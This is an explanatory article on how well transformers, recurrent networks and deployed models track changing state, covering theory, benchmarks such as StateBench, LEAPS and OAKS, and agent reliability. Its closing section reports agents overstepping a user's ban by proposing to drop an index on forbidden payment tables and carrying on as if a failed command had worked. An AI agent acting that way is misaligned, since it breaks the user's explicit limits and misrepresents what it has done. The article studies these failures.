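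With self-updates, a reader has to count every update but can ignore the order, since adding 3 and then 5 is the same as adding 5 and then 3. With swaps, the order matters too. Suppose Ann is in the attic, Ben in the basement and Cal in the cellar. If Ann and Ben swap rooms, and then Ben and Cal do, Ann ends up in the basement, Ben in the cellar and Cal in the attic. If the same two swaps happen in reverse order, everyone ends up somewhere else, with Ann in the cellar, Ben in the attic and Cal in the basement.

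In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite monoid can be built from a few kinds of simple piece, roughly as every whole number can be built from primes. The pieces are a flag that can be set only once, a flag that can be overwritten, a counter that wraps round after a prime number of steps, and groups of rearrangements that cannot be broken down further. The hardest piece a problem requires determines its level.

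The smallest group of rearrangements that cannot be broken down into wrap-around counters involves five items. Swaps among two, three or four items can be, so strictly speaking they belong in the same class as the light switch. StateBench problems have 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables, so its swap problems with two or four variables are formally no harder than self-updates. A reader still has to apply every swap in order, but the theorems about swaps do not apply to these smaller problems.

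### What transformers and recurrent networks can compute

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how a transformer's fixed number of layers may limit its ability to track state. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can count. Tracking swaps among five items is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class that includes TC0 and allows circuits to grow slowly deeper as the input gets longer. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but this is unproven. If they do, no fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can track such swaps over stories of every length.

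At the easier levels, whether a network can track changes at any length depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. To find the last write, an attention head has to tell the latest position from all the earlier ones, and a longer story has more positions to tell apart. Counting flips has the same problem. The table lists the kinds of change each design can track at any length, according to the proofs that StateBench collects or adds.

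| Design | Precision of its numbers | What it can track |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | fixed | write-once values |
| Transformer | fixed, except inside the sums that attention computes | write-once values and some overwrites |
| Transformer with idealised attention | grows with the logarithm of the length | everything except swaps among five or more items, if the conjecture holds |
| Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues | fixed | write-once values, overwrites and some self-updates |
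| Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | fixed | all four kinds |

In idealised attention, a head divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. The same limit applies to ordinary attention with growing precision, but nobody knows whether such attention can track every self-update. The first row also depends on how sums are rounded, because under some rounding rules a fixed-precision transformer can handle some overwrites as well.

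Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent design. It keeps a table of numbers of fixed size and updates the table at every token, so it tracks incrementally by construction. Leaving out a gate that lets old content fade, the update is

S_t = (I − β k kᵀ) S_{t−1} + β k vᵀ

Here S is the table, v is new content, k selects the part of the table to change, and β sets how strongly to change it. With β at 1, the update can overwrite a row by erasing it and writing a new value there.

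Suppose two rows of the table contain 4 and 2, and the network has to swap them. If k = (1, −1)/√2, the update adds no new content, and β is 1, both rows become 3 and the original values are lost. If β is 2, the rows become 2 and 4. The original design kept β at 1 or below. Raising the limit to 2 allows a negative eigenvalue, so the update can reverse a direction in the table as well as shrink it, which is enough for the design to track swaps.

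Earlier work had proved that a network of this kind with β at 1 or below cannot track a light switch, but the proof assumed exact arithmetic. StateBench gets around this limit by rounding, with k = (−3, 4)/5 and β = 1. In exact arithmetic, applying this update a second time changes nothing, so the network's state cannot alternate. If the network rounds every product to the nearest 1/25, however, the update turns (9, 8)/25 into (10, 7)/25 and then back into (9, 8)/25, and the state keeps alternating for as long as the updates continue. This is a curiosity, but it is a good reason to check a proof's assumptions about precision before relying on it to rule out what a network can track.

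Recurrence alone is not enough. Merrill and colleagues point out that early recurrent designs such as Mamba have the same theoretical limits as transformers. Recurrent networks also have a fixed amount of memory, so they do badly at recalling one item from a long list, which transformers do easily.

Some questions need both abilities. For example, five people might keep swapping locker keys in a school with thousands of lockers, and the question is what is in Ann's locker. Merrill and colleagues proved that, under the same conjecture, neither design alone can solve this kind of problem at every length, but a hybrid with both kinds of layer can. In their experiments with small models, the transformer soon failed as the number of swaps grew, the recurrent network failed as the list grew, and the hybrid handled both.

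### How many layers a story needs

The impossibility result for transformers concerns stories of unlimited length. For a story of known length, one can ask how many layers are enough.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, proved that a transformer needs at least log₂(n + 1) layers to track a chain of n changes, each depending on the one before. Their proof assumes that a single layer can connect only changes that depend directly on one another. A chain of 15 changes therefore needs at least four layers. When they trained small transformers on such chains, accuracy was 49.9% with one layer, 77.6% with two and 90.9% with three. The models needed four or five layers to reach 100%. A modified form of attention that follows a whole chain at once solved the task with one layer.

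*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) had already given a construction in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved a similar result for a more realistic transformer. By their formula, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to track n changes of any finite kind, including swaps. That gives 64 changes for a model with 32 layers and 262,144 for one with 80. (They quote about 107 and 440,000, which ignores the rounding up in the formula.)

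They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on sequences of rearrangements of five items and found the longest sequence on which each was at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers, and the fitted line gives about 310 rearrangements at 24 layers. Widening the network helped far less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements.

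These results make the depth limit seem less severe, because a large modern model has, in principle, enough layers for very long stories. But the models in these experiments had learned only this task. A general-purpose model must use the same layers to read the sentences, work out who "she" refers to and choose its words, so it probably reaches the limit on much shorter stories.

### States that move up through the layers

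Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the layer in which a transformer computes a state matters as much as whether it can compute it. Attention in one layer draws on the output of the layer below, so if the model works out a state in layer 6 at one token, later tokens can use it only from layer 7 upward. The next state depends on the first, so it must be computed in a higher layer still. If the state needs updating at every step, the model eventually runs out of layers. The same constraint applied to the Othello model.

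They illustrate the problem with a story about Fred, who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When a user asked about footwear, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the bank as a river bank. When the user then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said he very probably would. An experiment by Lepori and colleagues on Gemma 2 suggests why. At the word "bank", the early layers represented a mixture of both meanings, and only the deeper layers settled on the river. The early layers of later tokens did not have access to that result, so they could still connect banks with cash machines.

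Mozer and colleagues note that newer models rarely make this mistake, and concede that transformers often avoid moving the state up through the layers. A model can look up an old fact instead of carrying it forward, combine changes in groups as the associative scan does, or track two people separately when neither affects the other. Their argument is therefore weakest for overwrites, where looking back is enough. It is stronger for changes that depend on the current state, especially when the story also uses that state at every step. Repeating the same layers more often, as looped transformers do, doesn't remove the problem, because the state still moves upward. They favour sending information from deep layers back to shallow ones, but the model would then have to process text in sequence during training, which is much slower.

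### What the StateBench experiments found

To compare the levels fairly, StateBench starts with a problem made of swaps and overwrites and derives the other three versions from it. The self-update version replaces each copied value with an addition that gives the same result, the overwrite version states the value directly, and the write-once version uses the variable's starting value instead. All four versions have the same number of variables and changes, in the same places. The problems contain from 8 to 64,000 changes, and each comes in six formats, including code, spreadsheet instructions and the story about people in rooms.

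Sensitivity is the share of steps at which altering a variable's value could affect the final state. Its median was 8% for write-once values and overwrites, but 76% for self-updates and 75% for swaps. Sensitivity clustered at both the high and low ends in a set of short Python programs that researchers use to test code understanding, so real code contains many changes that are hard to track.

The first experiment used transformers with 275 million parameters, trained from scratch on these problems with 8 to 256 changes. They learned write-once values and overwrites well at those lengths. Versions without position information got worse as soon as problems exceeded the training length, and versions with it stayed accurate only up to about ten times that length. The transformers were not fully accurate on swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on.

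The Gated DeltaNet models were perfect on write-once values, overwrites and self-updates, up to 64,000 changes. They also learned swaps at the training lengths. Models with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate on swaps up to about ten times the training length, while those without them got worse as soon as sequences exceeded it. Hybrids of the two designs behaved much like the recurrent networks.

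The results only partly match the theory. In principle, a transformer with fixed precision can track write-once values at any length, and Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues can track swaps at any length, but neither did so after training. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

The second experiment tested open models trained on ordinary text, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart. Each problem had five possible final states, so guessing would score 20%. The researchers reported each model's best result across the six formats, which is generous scoring. Nearly all the models did well on write-once values. On overwrites, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90%, and accuracy fell further on inputs longer than most of their training inputs. On swaps, every model scored at chance at every length.

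The hybrid has the layers it needs for swaps, which suggests that its failure comes from the training data. Ordinary text probably gives a model little practice at following long series of exchanges. Format also strongly affected the results. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once values presented as "magic numbers" hidden in an essay, a format familiar from an earlier benchmark, but close to chance when the same problems were about spreadsheet cells.

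The third experiment tested four commercial models from September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna), which had to produce the final state rather than choose from options. All four did well on write-once values and overwrites. On self-updates and swaps, their scores fell as the problems got longer, coming close to zero on inputs of between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

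Differences in length and in the number of things to track may explain why Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, followed 1,000 swaps correctly in all five of Lee's documents. A thousand lines like "X and Y swapped rooms" come to about 5,000 words, which is shorter than the inputs on which the StateBench scores collapsed. Lee's models also had only five people to follow, whereas some StateBench problems have 16 variables. Current models can follow swaps for much longer than the open models can, but not yet over the full length of text they accept.

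### Writing the state down

Lee's models could reason in writing before they answered, which gets around the depth limit. The model writes a state computed in its top layers as a word, then reads that word at its bottom layer when it produces the next token. Each written token gives the model another pass through all its layers, starting from a state it has already worked out.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare a model's written reasoning to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word each time. Anything you want to keep has to go on the board, and they describe the written text as likewise the only thing that carries information from one token to the next. Transformers do store hidden states between tokens to save time, but the model could recompute these exactly from the text.

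The number of steps a model has to write out depends on the kind of change. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only one token at a time. It finds that every finite problem requires either no written steps or a number proportional to the length of the input. Write-once values and overwrites require none, while self-updates and swaps require the proportional number. With a light switch, for example, missing a single flip reverses the answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a proportional number of steps is also enough, whereas a number that grows only with the logarithm of the length helps very little.

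The simplified transformer is weaker than the idealised one in the table above, which can count flips without writing anything. Still, experimental results match the theory. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to track a light switch through up to 500 flips. The models succeeded when they wrote down the switch's position after every flip, or every second or third flip, but not when they wrote it less often.

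The longest StateBench problems have 64,000 changes, so writing one ten-token line per change would take 640,000 tokens. Writing out all 16 variables after each change would take more than a million values, although models trained to write the full state did much better than models that wrote only what had changed.

Mistakes also accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time would complete 1,000 swaps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 64,000 swaps only about once in 600 attempts. An overwrite can erase an earlier mistake because the new value doesn't depend on the old one, whereas a swap moves the wrong value somewhere else.

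Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the error rate itself rises as the reasoning gets longer. They gave models puzzles that require a series of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30 and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Twelve models solved 17% to 42% of the puzzles using written reasoning, and 76% to 94% when they could use tools that did the exact computation.

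Guo and colleagues conclude that the architecture limits unaided reasoning to roughly 19 to 31 steps, where accuracy falls to half. That cannot be a limit on tracking in general, because newer models have followed 1,000 swaps. The paper's puzzles also require a model to choose the moves, which is harder than applying moves that a text supplies. The advantage of tools is more convincing, since a program that applies swaps stays just as accurate as the list grows.

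A model can write down a state and then fail to use it. Mozer and colleagues asked a reasoning version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It chose 42 in its written reasoning but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

A model's written reasoning also does not have to contain every state the model has worked out. Levy and colleagues give the example of a function that computes two numbers of a series at a time and writes down only the second. The models that tracked the light switch while writing every third position must have done something similar. A wrong state in the written reasoning is a real error, but a missing state may only mean that the model did not need to write it.

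## What happens as the context gets longer

A longer story usually contains more events, so most tests of long inputs simultaneously increase the number of tokens, the number of changes, and the distance between a change and the question that depends on it. If accuracy falls as the input grows, any of the three could be the cause. A model that got one change in every thousand wrong, whatever the length, would do worse on longer stories because they contain more changes.

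A tester can vary each quantity separately. Suppose five people keep swapping rooms. Their starting rooms and all the swaps fall within one 6,000-token stretch, with unrelated text around it and between the swaps.

| Version | Total tokens | Swaps | Tokens between the last swap and the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 16 | 1,000 |
| More tokens | 400,000 | 16 | 1,000 |
| More changes | 100,000 | 256 | 1,000 |
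| More distance | 100,000 | 16 | 80,000 |

The tester adds tokens by putting more unrelated text before the stretch, which keeps every swap the same distance from the question. The tester adds changes by replacing unrelated sentences inside the stretch with swaps, and adds distance by moving the whole stretch towards the beginning. Comparing each version with the original shows the effect of changing one quantity.

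### Finding a planted sentence

The best-known test of long inputs is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a sentence in a long document and asks a question that it answers. The document never updates the hidden fact, so the model has no state to track, and a rule that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question could pass at any length. A high score shows that a model can locate relevant text, which is the first step of on-demand reconstruction, but not that it can apply a series of changes once it has located them.

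Even locating a sentence can get harder as the input grows. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, at eight input lengths (*Context Rot*, 2025). Accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the hidden sentence had less similar wording. It also fell when the document contained near misses, such as writing advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference. Oddly, models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays.

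Chroma also asked models 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens. The models did much better when they received only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, so the extra text alone was enough to make their answers worse.

Chroma deliberately kept the task the same as the input grew, and notes that other tests do not. In Graphwalks, for example, a model has to follow links through a network that grows with the input. Latent List keeps the task more constant by having the model perform a fixed number of operations on a Python list however long the input is. But padding the input with list operations that cancelled each other out hurt models more than padding it with print statements.

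### Experiments that vary one quantity

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment close to one row of the table above, in which the number of changes stayed fixed while the input grew. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, found a planted fact every time in inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a variable through six steps fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. These figures are rough because there were only 30 trials at each length, but the gap between the two tasks is too large to be noise.

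In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, changing "visual art", for example, from Pollock to Basquiat. At the end, the models had to name the latest value in each category. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, and it still fell when Wang and Sun held the input length constant. Most wrong answers were outdated values.

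Each update overwrites an old value, which is the easiest case to track after write-once values. A rule that reported the last value named with each category would have scored 100%. Telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped. Larger models handled more updates, but a larger context window made no significant difference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports a similar weakness in 39 models. In all of them, old values interfered with the recall of new ones more than new values interfered with the recall of old ones. People who memorise pairs of words usually show the opposite pattern.

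Fewer studies have looked at the effect of distance. In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out which people or events in a long text were connected. They separately varied the number of connections and the distance between related descriptions. GPT-4o, o1 and the other models did worse as either increased, mostly because they missed connections and less often because they invented them. Since none of the facts changed, the results are evidence about how well models find information in a text, not how well they keep track of changes.

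*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful separation between finding an event in a text and working out the situation at the end. Jev is a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. The texts were logs of up to 20,000 tokens in which users joined and left projects. For each log, Jev had to identify what one user did on a certain day and which projects that user belonged to at the end.

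Jev answered every question about a single day correctly, at every length. On questions about the final state, it began to make mistakes when the user had two updates, and after 16 updates it was right 61% of the time. Yang and colleagues then changed the logs to find out why.

| Log, with 16 updates for the user in question | Jev's accuracy on the final state |
|---|---|
| Original, with other users' entries mixed in | 61% |
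| Only this user's entries | 100% |
| This user's entries together at the end, other users' entries before them | 64% |
| The same, with essays in place of the other users' entries | 99% |

The last two logs have the same length and the same updates in the same places, so none of the three quantities can explain the difference between 64% and 99%. The difference comes from the other users' entries, which resemble the ones that matter. The number of similar entries is a fourth quantity that tends to grow with length, and a tester who pads a story only with essays will miss its effect. For an open model of the same type with 4 billion parameters, similar entries were not the only problem. It got only 67% right even when the log contained nothing but the relevant entries, so it also had trouble combining them.

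### LEAPS

The fullest evidence about state tracking over long inputs comes from LEAPS, an October 2026 benchmark by Yen and colleagues. Six of its twelve data sets test state tracking, and the other six test whether models can learn a pattern, such as a chess player's style, from many examples. The table describes the tracking tasks. The naive answer, which Yen and colleagues use as a baseline, is what someone who had lost track might guess.

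| Task | What changes | What the model has to give | Naive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups | cups swap places on 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls | the positions of the balls on one table | random cups, about 20% right |
| Coins | simulated players add coins to piles, remove them, or swap two piles | the number of coins in three piles | the starting numbers |
| Order book | ten simulated traders place and cancel orders | how many shares a new order would trade, and at what average price | the size and price in the question |
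| Machine-learning project | a history of commands advances several goals | a valid next command for one goal | none |
| Code tracking | real GitHub commits edit files | three to five lines of the final code | the original lines, always wrong |
| Commit order | two neighbouring real commits are in the wrong order | which two | a random pair |

In the first version of Yen and colleagues' coins task, adding a coin and removing one were equally likely for every pile, so the piles stayed near their starting sizes and a model could score well by repeating the opening description. To prevent this, they gave each pile its own probability of growing, which made the starting numbers a worse guess.

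LEAPS tested 30 models. Five were commercial (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and took inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, while the other 25 had open weights and took up to 128,000. The instructions told models not to use code on the tracking tasks, since a program of a few lines can follow the cups perfectly. LEAPS therefore measures what models can track unaided, and a model that can run programs should do much better on the simulated tasks.

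At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models scored close to the maximum on recall tests. On the cups, coins and order book tests, they often did no better than the naive answers, and some did worse. Each result is based on 50 questions, which is too few to rank the models but enough to show that most of them had lost track of the cups.

The table shows how the average over all six tracking tasks fell at shorter lengths. Yen and colleagues give these averages in standard deviations from the mean across all models and lengths.

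| Model | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, base version | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, with written reasoning | 0.97 | −0.23 | −0.48 | −0.62 | −0.93 |
| Naive answers | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.40 |

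The three commercial models have nearly equal scores at the shortest context length but very different scores at the longest. The base version of Qwen3.5 shows most clearly that recall is a poor guide to tracking. Its recall was 96% at 8,000 tokens and 98% at 128,000, while its tracking fell most of the way to the level of the naive answers.

LEAPS does not separate the three quantities, because its inputs grow by adding more operations. Distance is partly an exception. In the cups task, each swap happens on a random table, so the last swap on the table in question comes about 100 swaps before the end at every length. The number of relevant changes grows with length, but at 15 to 20 tokens a swap, an input of 512,000 tokens contains roughly 30,000 swaps, and only about 300 of them are on that table. In Lee's tests, three newer models followed 1,000 swaps when they could reason in writing.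 The hard part may therefore be picking 300 lines out of 30,000 that look just like them, as it was for Jev with its 16.

When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps in the coins task from 10% to 90%, the scores of the four models they tested dropped by as much as half on short inputs, which fits the idea that swaps are harder than additions. Near 128,000 tokens, the models scored about 60% on both versions, an average error of about 40 coins per pile. Always answering 50 would have scored at least 50%, because no pile can hold more than 100 coins.

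The other variation listed the trading orders from newest to oldest. Scores mostly changed by less than three points, which Yen and colleagues take as a sign that models do not necessarily work through the events in order. It could also mean that the models were tracking so little that the order made no difference.

### When reasoning makes the score worse

In LEAPS, models that reason in writing often did worse than the base versions they came from, although in other tests written reasoning was what let models follow long series of swaps. The reason seems to be the limit on how much they could write. Yen and colleagues gave them 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, but many used them all going through the operations one at a time and never gave an answer.

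Copying out every operation takes about as many tokens as the input. An allowance of 16,000 tokens is therefore plenty for an input of 8,000, barely enough for one of 16,000, and too small for anything longer. Qwen3.5's results in the table fit this pattern well. With written reasoning, it beats its base version at 8,000 tokens but does worse at every greater length. It is about level with the naive answers at 16,000 tokens and below them after that. This would be expected if the model often gave no answer, because even a bad guess earns partial credit on coins, while an unfinished answer presumably earns none.

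Yen and colleagues tested thinking allowances of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Scores sometimes rose between 8,000 and 16,000 but did not improve after that, and the researchers conclude that more thinking is not enough. The experiment does not quite support that conclusion, since even 32,000 tokens is only half of the shorter input. It shows that a somewhat larger allowance does not help a model that copies the whole input into its thinking. A model that wrote out only the 300 relevant swaps would need about 6,000 tokens, so the strategy matters more than the allowance.

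Some low scores at 128,000 tokens occurred simply because the input and the output allowance together exceeded the context window of several older open models. Yen and colleagues note that such models can score close to zero at that length.

### Models released since

The newest models in LEAPS date from July 2026, and recall has improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives results on a test in which a model must find the right one of eight similar requests in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement includes no comparable test of state tracking.

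The closest results for tracking come from StateBench, where September 2026 models scored near zero on the longer self-update and swap problems. Those problems test the same skill as the cups and coins. The gap between recall and tracking therefore seems to have persisted through at least one generation of models, and it may have widened because recall has improved so much.

### A novel and its chapters

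Lists of swaps are very different from the stories that situation models were meant to explain. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from early 2025 on 40 English novels, ten in each of four length ranges, from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. The models had to summarize each novel in one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and say how much time passes in the story.

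Nobody had written down the right answers for whole novels, and paying people to do so would have been expensive. So Hamilton and colleagues asked each model the same questions about one chapter at a time, combined its answers, and measured how closely its answer about the whole novel matched the combined one. The average chapter has about 3,700 tokens, which any of these models can handle. A score of 1 means the two answers match. The table gives the scores for GPT-4.1, the most consistent model across lengths.

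| GPT-4.1 | Under 32K tokens | 32K–64K | 64K–128K | Over 128K | Random pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Characters' locations | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Time passed | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models keeps a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. GPT-4.1's understanding of locations and time was unstable beyond that length, but its summaries did not decline. Several other models' time estimates were as good for the longest novels as for the shortest.

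The low scores for locations are hard to interpret because they are low even for short novels. If a model's answers about a 30,000-token book hardly match its answers about the individual chapters, the chapter answers may be part of the problem. A chapter that opens mid-conversation may not establish where anyone is. A whole novel may also support more than one reasonable description of a character's last location, and two descriptions can name the same place in different words. The scores do still decline as novels get longer, but they measure only agreement between two answers, and both could be wrong.

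One part of the experiment varies the amount of text while keeping the question and the relevant changes the same. Hamilton and colleagues asked about only the first quarter of a novel, sometimes giving the model the whole book and sometimes cutting it off at that point. Models did better with the shorter text, especially when the book was long. However, the rest of a novel adds more than length, because it contains later locations for the same characters, which the model has to ignore.

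### The same question at every step

A single question at the end of a text cannot show when a model went wrong. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAKS, a benchmark that repeats each question after every 2,000 tokens. Its texts are 39 novels and a set of bAbI stories padded to 128,000 tokens. The right answer changes 4.7 times per question on average. For the novels, the researchers paid people who knew the books to check the answers at every point, which gives OAKS a human standard that *Too Long, Didn't Model* lacks.

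Across 14 models, average accuracy was 39.4% on the bAbI texts and 57.5% on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the bAbI texts (66.3%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the novels (76.7%). On the bAbI texts, accuracy was 42.2% for questions whose answers rarely changed and 33.3% for those whose answers changed often. The texts were the same length for both groups, which is further evidence that the number of changes affects accuracy independently of length, though the groups probably also differ in the kind of question.

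Accuracy fell at later points in the bAbI texts but held up better in the novels. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because novels often repeat important information, while bAbI texts usually state a fact only once.

They also divided each model's errors into three kinds, based on phases, which are stretches of text during which the right answer stays the same. A model can reach the right answer late in a phase, reach it and then give a wrong answer before the phase ends, or never give it during the phase. The table shows the share of all points in the bAbI texts at which each kind of error occurred.

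| Model | Right | Whole phase missed | Not yet right | Right earlier in the phase, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.8% | 30.3% | 5.4% | 26.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 37.5% | 15.1% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35.8% | 23.2% | 6.9% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, with written reasoning | 43.6% | 10.4% | 9.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written reasoning | 56.2% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 31.8% |

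Delays in state tracking, which the abstract mentions, are the smallest group of errors for every model. Errors made after a model has already given the right answer are much more common. Some delays may be counted as missed phases, because a model that updates too slowly will miss a short phase altogether.

Most of these models keep no memory from one question to the next, so a later wrong answer doesn't mean they forgot something they knew. In the basic setting, the model receives each question together with all the text so far and reads it afresh. If it answers correctly at one point and wrongly 2,000 tokens later, although nothing relevant has changed, either the added text interfered or the answer varied by chance. Chance probably plays some part, since the researchers mostly used a setting that makes answers partly random.

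On the bAbI texts, written reasoning improved the score of every model tested with and without it, by 8 to 17 percentage points. In LEAPS it hurt several models, probably because a model can easily write out the handful of updates in a bAbI text but not thousands of swaps.

Kim and colleagues also tried three systems that keep a separate memory and update it as the text arrives, all built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best of them, MemAgent, scored 31.3% on the bAbI texts, compared with 24.7% for the model alone and 32.4% for the model with a search tool that picked out relevant passages. MemAgent did slightly better than the search tool on questions whose answers changed often. But search lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 66.3% to 51.3%, perhaps because it left out passages the model needed.

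### Telling the causes of a decline apart

If scores fall as the context gets longer, the model may have lost the state while applying the changes, failed to find some of the changes, or run out of room to write. The last is the easiest to detect, because a tester can count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones and repeat the test with an output limit larger than the input. LEAPS results for reasoning models mix unfinished and wrong answers, so a low score there may be weak evidence of poor tracking.

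A tester can separate a failed search from a lost state by asking several questions about the same text, as Yang and colleagues did. Their results show that asking about one change at a time isn't enough. Jev found any single entry perfectly and could combine 16 entries when it saw only those, but it could not do both at once in a log full of similar entries. Its wrong answers support this reading, since 134 of the 145 were earlier states of the same user, as though Jev had left out the latest updates.

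A better prompt for the cups task would be "List every swap on table 58, in order." If the list is incomplete, the model has failed to find every swap. If the list is complete but the model still gets the final positions wrong, it cannot apply the swaps reliably. Deleting the other 99 tables from the input should help with the first problem but not the second.

Researchers can also give the model the state and test whether it can use it. When Yang and colleagues added a correct one-line summary to the log, Jev answered every question about the final state correctly. When the summary left out the last update, Jev usually repeated the outdated state, although the log contradicted it.

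The right remedy for a decline depends on its cause. If the problem is search or length, shortening the input should help. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when the system regularly condensed the text to keep the context short. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening the context made older models decline faster, and attributes the decline to the number of steps. If each change carries some risk of error, shortening the text cannot remove that risk.

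Swaps can also be used to test whether a model kept a running state in the first place. A tester could cut the same text off after 100 swaps, 200 swaps and so on, and each time ask the model to say immediately where everyone is. In a transformer, the hidden states for the first 300 swaps are the same whatever follows them. If the model relied on a running state that was wrong after 300 swaps, its answer after 400 would almost certainly be wrong too, because further swaps move a mistake around without correcting it. A model that is wrong at 300 and right at 400 therefore almost certainly worked out the two answers separately.

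## What state tracking means for the reliability of agents

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action through a tool, such as a file editor, browser or email account, reads the result and chooses the next action. A model that loses track of a coin in a story gives a wrong answer, but an agent that loses track of the current state acts on its mistake. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) lists misdirected payments and spurious messages among the consequences.

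An agent's state is also harder to follow than a story's, because the agent's own actions change it and so do other people and programs, often without notice. The agent has to track four things, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| What the agent must track | Example | Can it check later? |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | which columns a database table has | usually, with a tool |
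| Its own past actions | whether it has already sent an invoice | only if the action left a record |
| The goal | what the finished work must contain | only in the context or in notes |
| The user's changing instructions | a ban on touching payment data | by asking the user, which costs the user time |

### Three sources, and how each fails

An agent's context contains everything that has happened so far, as long as it fits in the context window. When it doesn't fit, the agent or the software around it replaces older text with notes and summaries. The agent can also look again, for example by reopening a file or reloading a page.

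An agent can fail because it misses a change that its context contains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents and sorted the failures by cause. In one of their examples, a shell command fails because the agent lacks permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. In another, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. During a later clean-up step, the agent proposes dropping an index on them, although the instruction is still in its context.

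A summary can drop a fact, as when a Minecraft agent loses its earlier navigation decisions because the software condensed the old steps. It can also keep a fact that is no longer true, as when Jev repeated an outdated summary even though the log contradicted it.

Agents that can recheck the current state still get it wrong, mostly because they don't recheck it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that keeps writing database queries from a table layout it read before someone renamed the columns. Some of those queries fail, and others return wrong results without an error message. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures this by changing which commands work and counting how often an agent still uses the old ones. Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters averaged 3.67 such uses per task, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93.

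Having the right fact in its context or memory is therefore not enough to make an agent reliable. *Operative Contexts* distinguishes an agent's stored memory from the information that guides its behaviour. An agent may have read the new column names and still write its query with the old ones.

### The arithmetic of small errors

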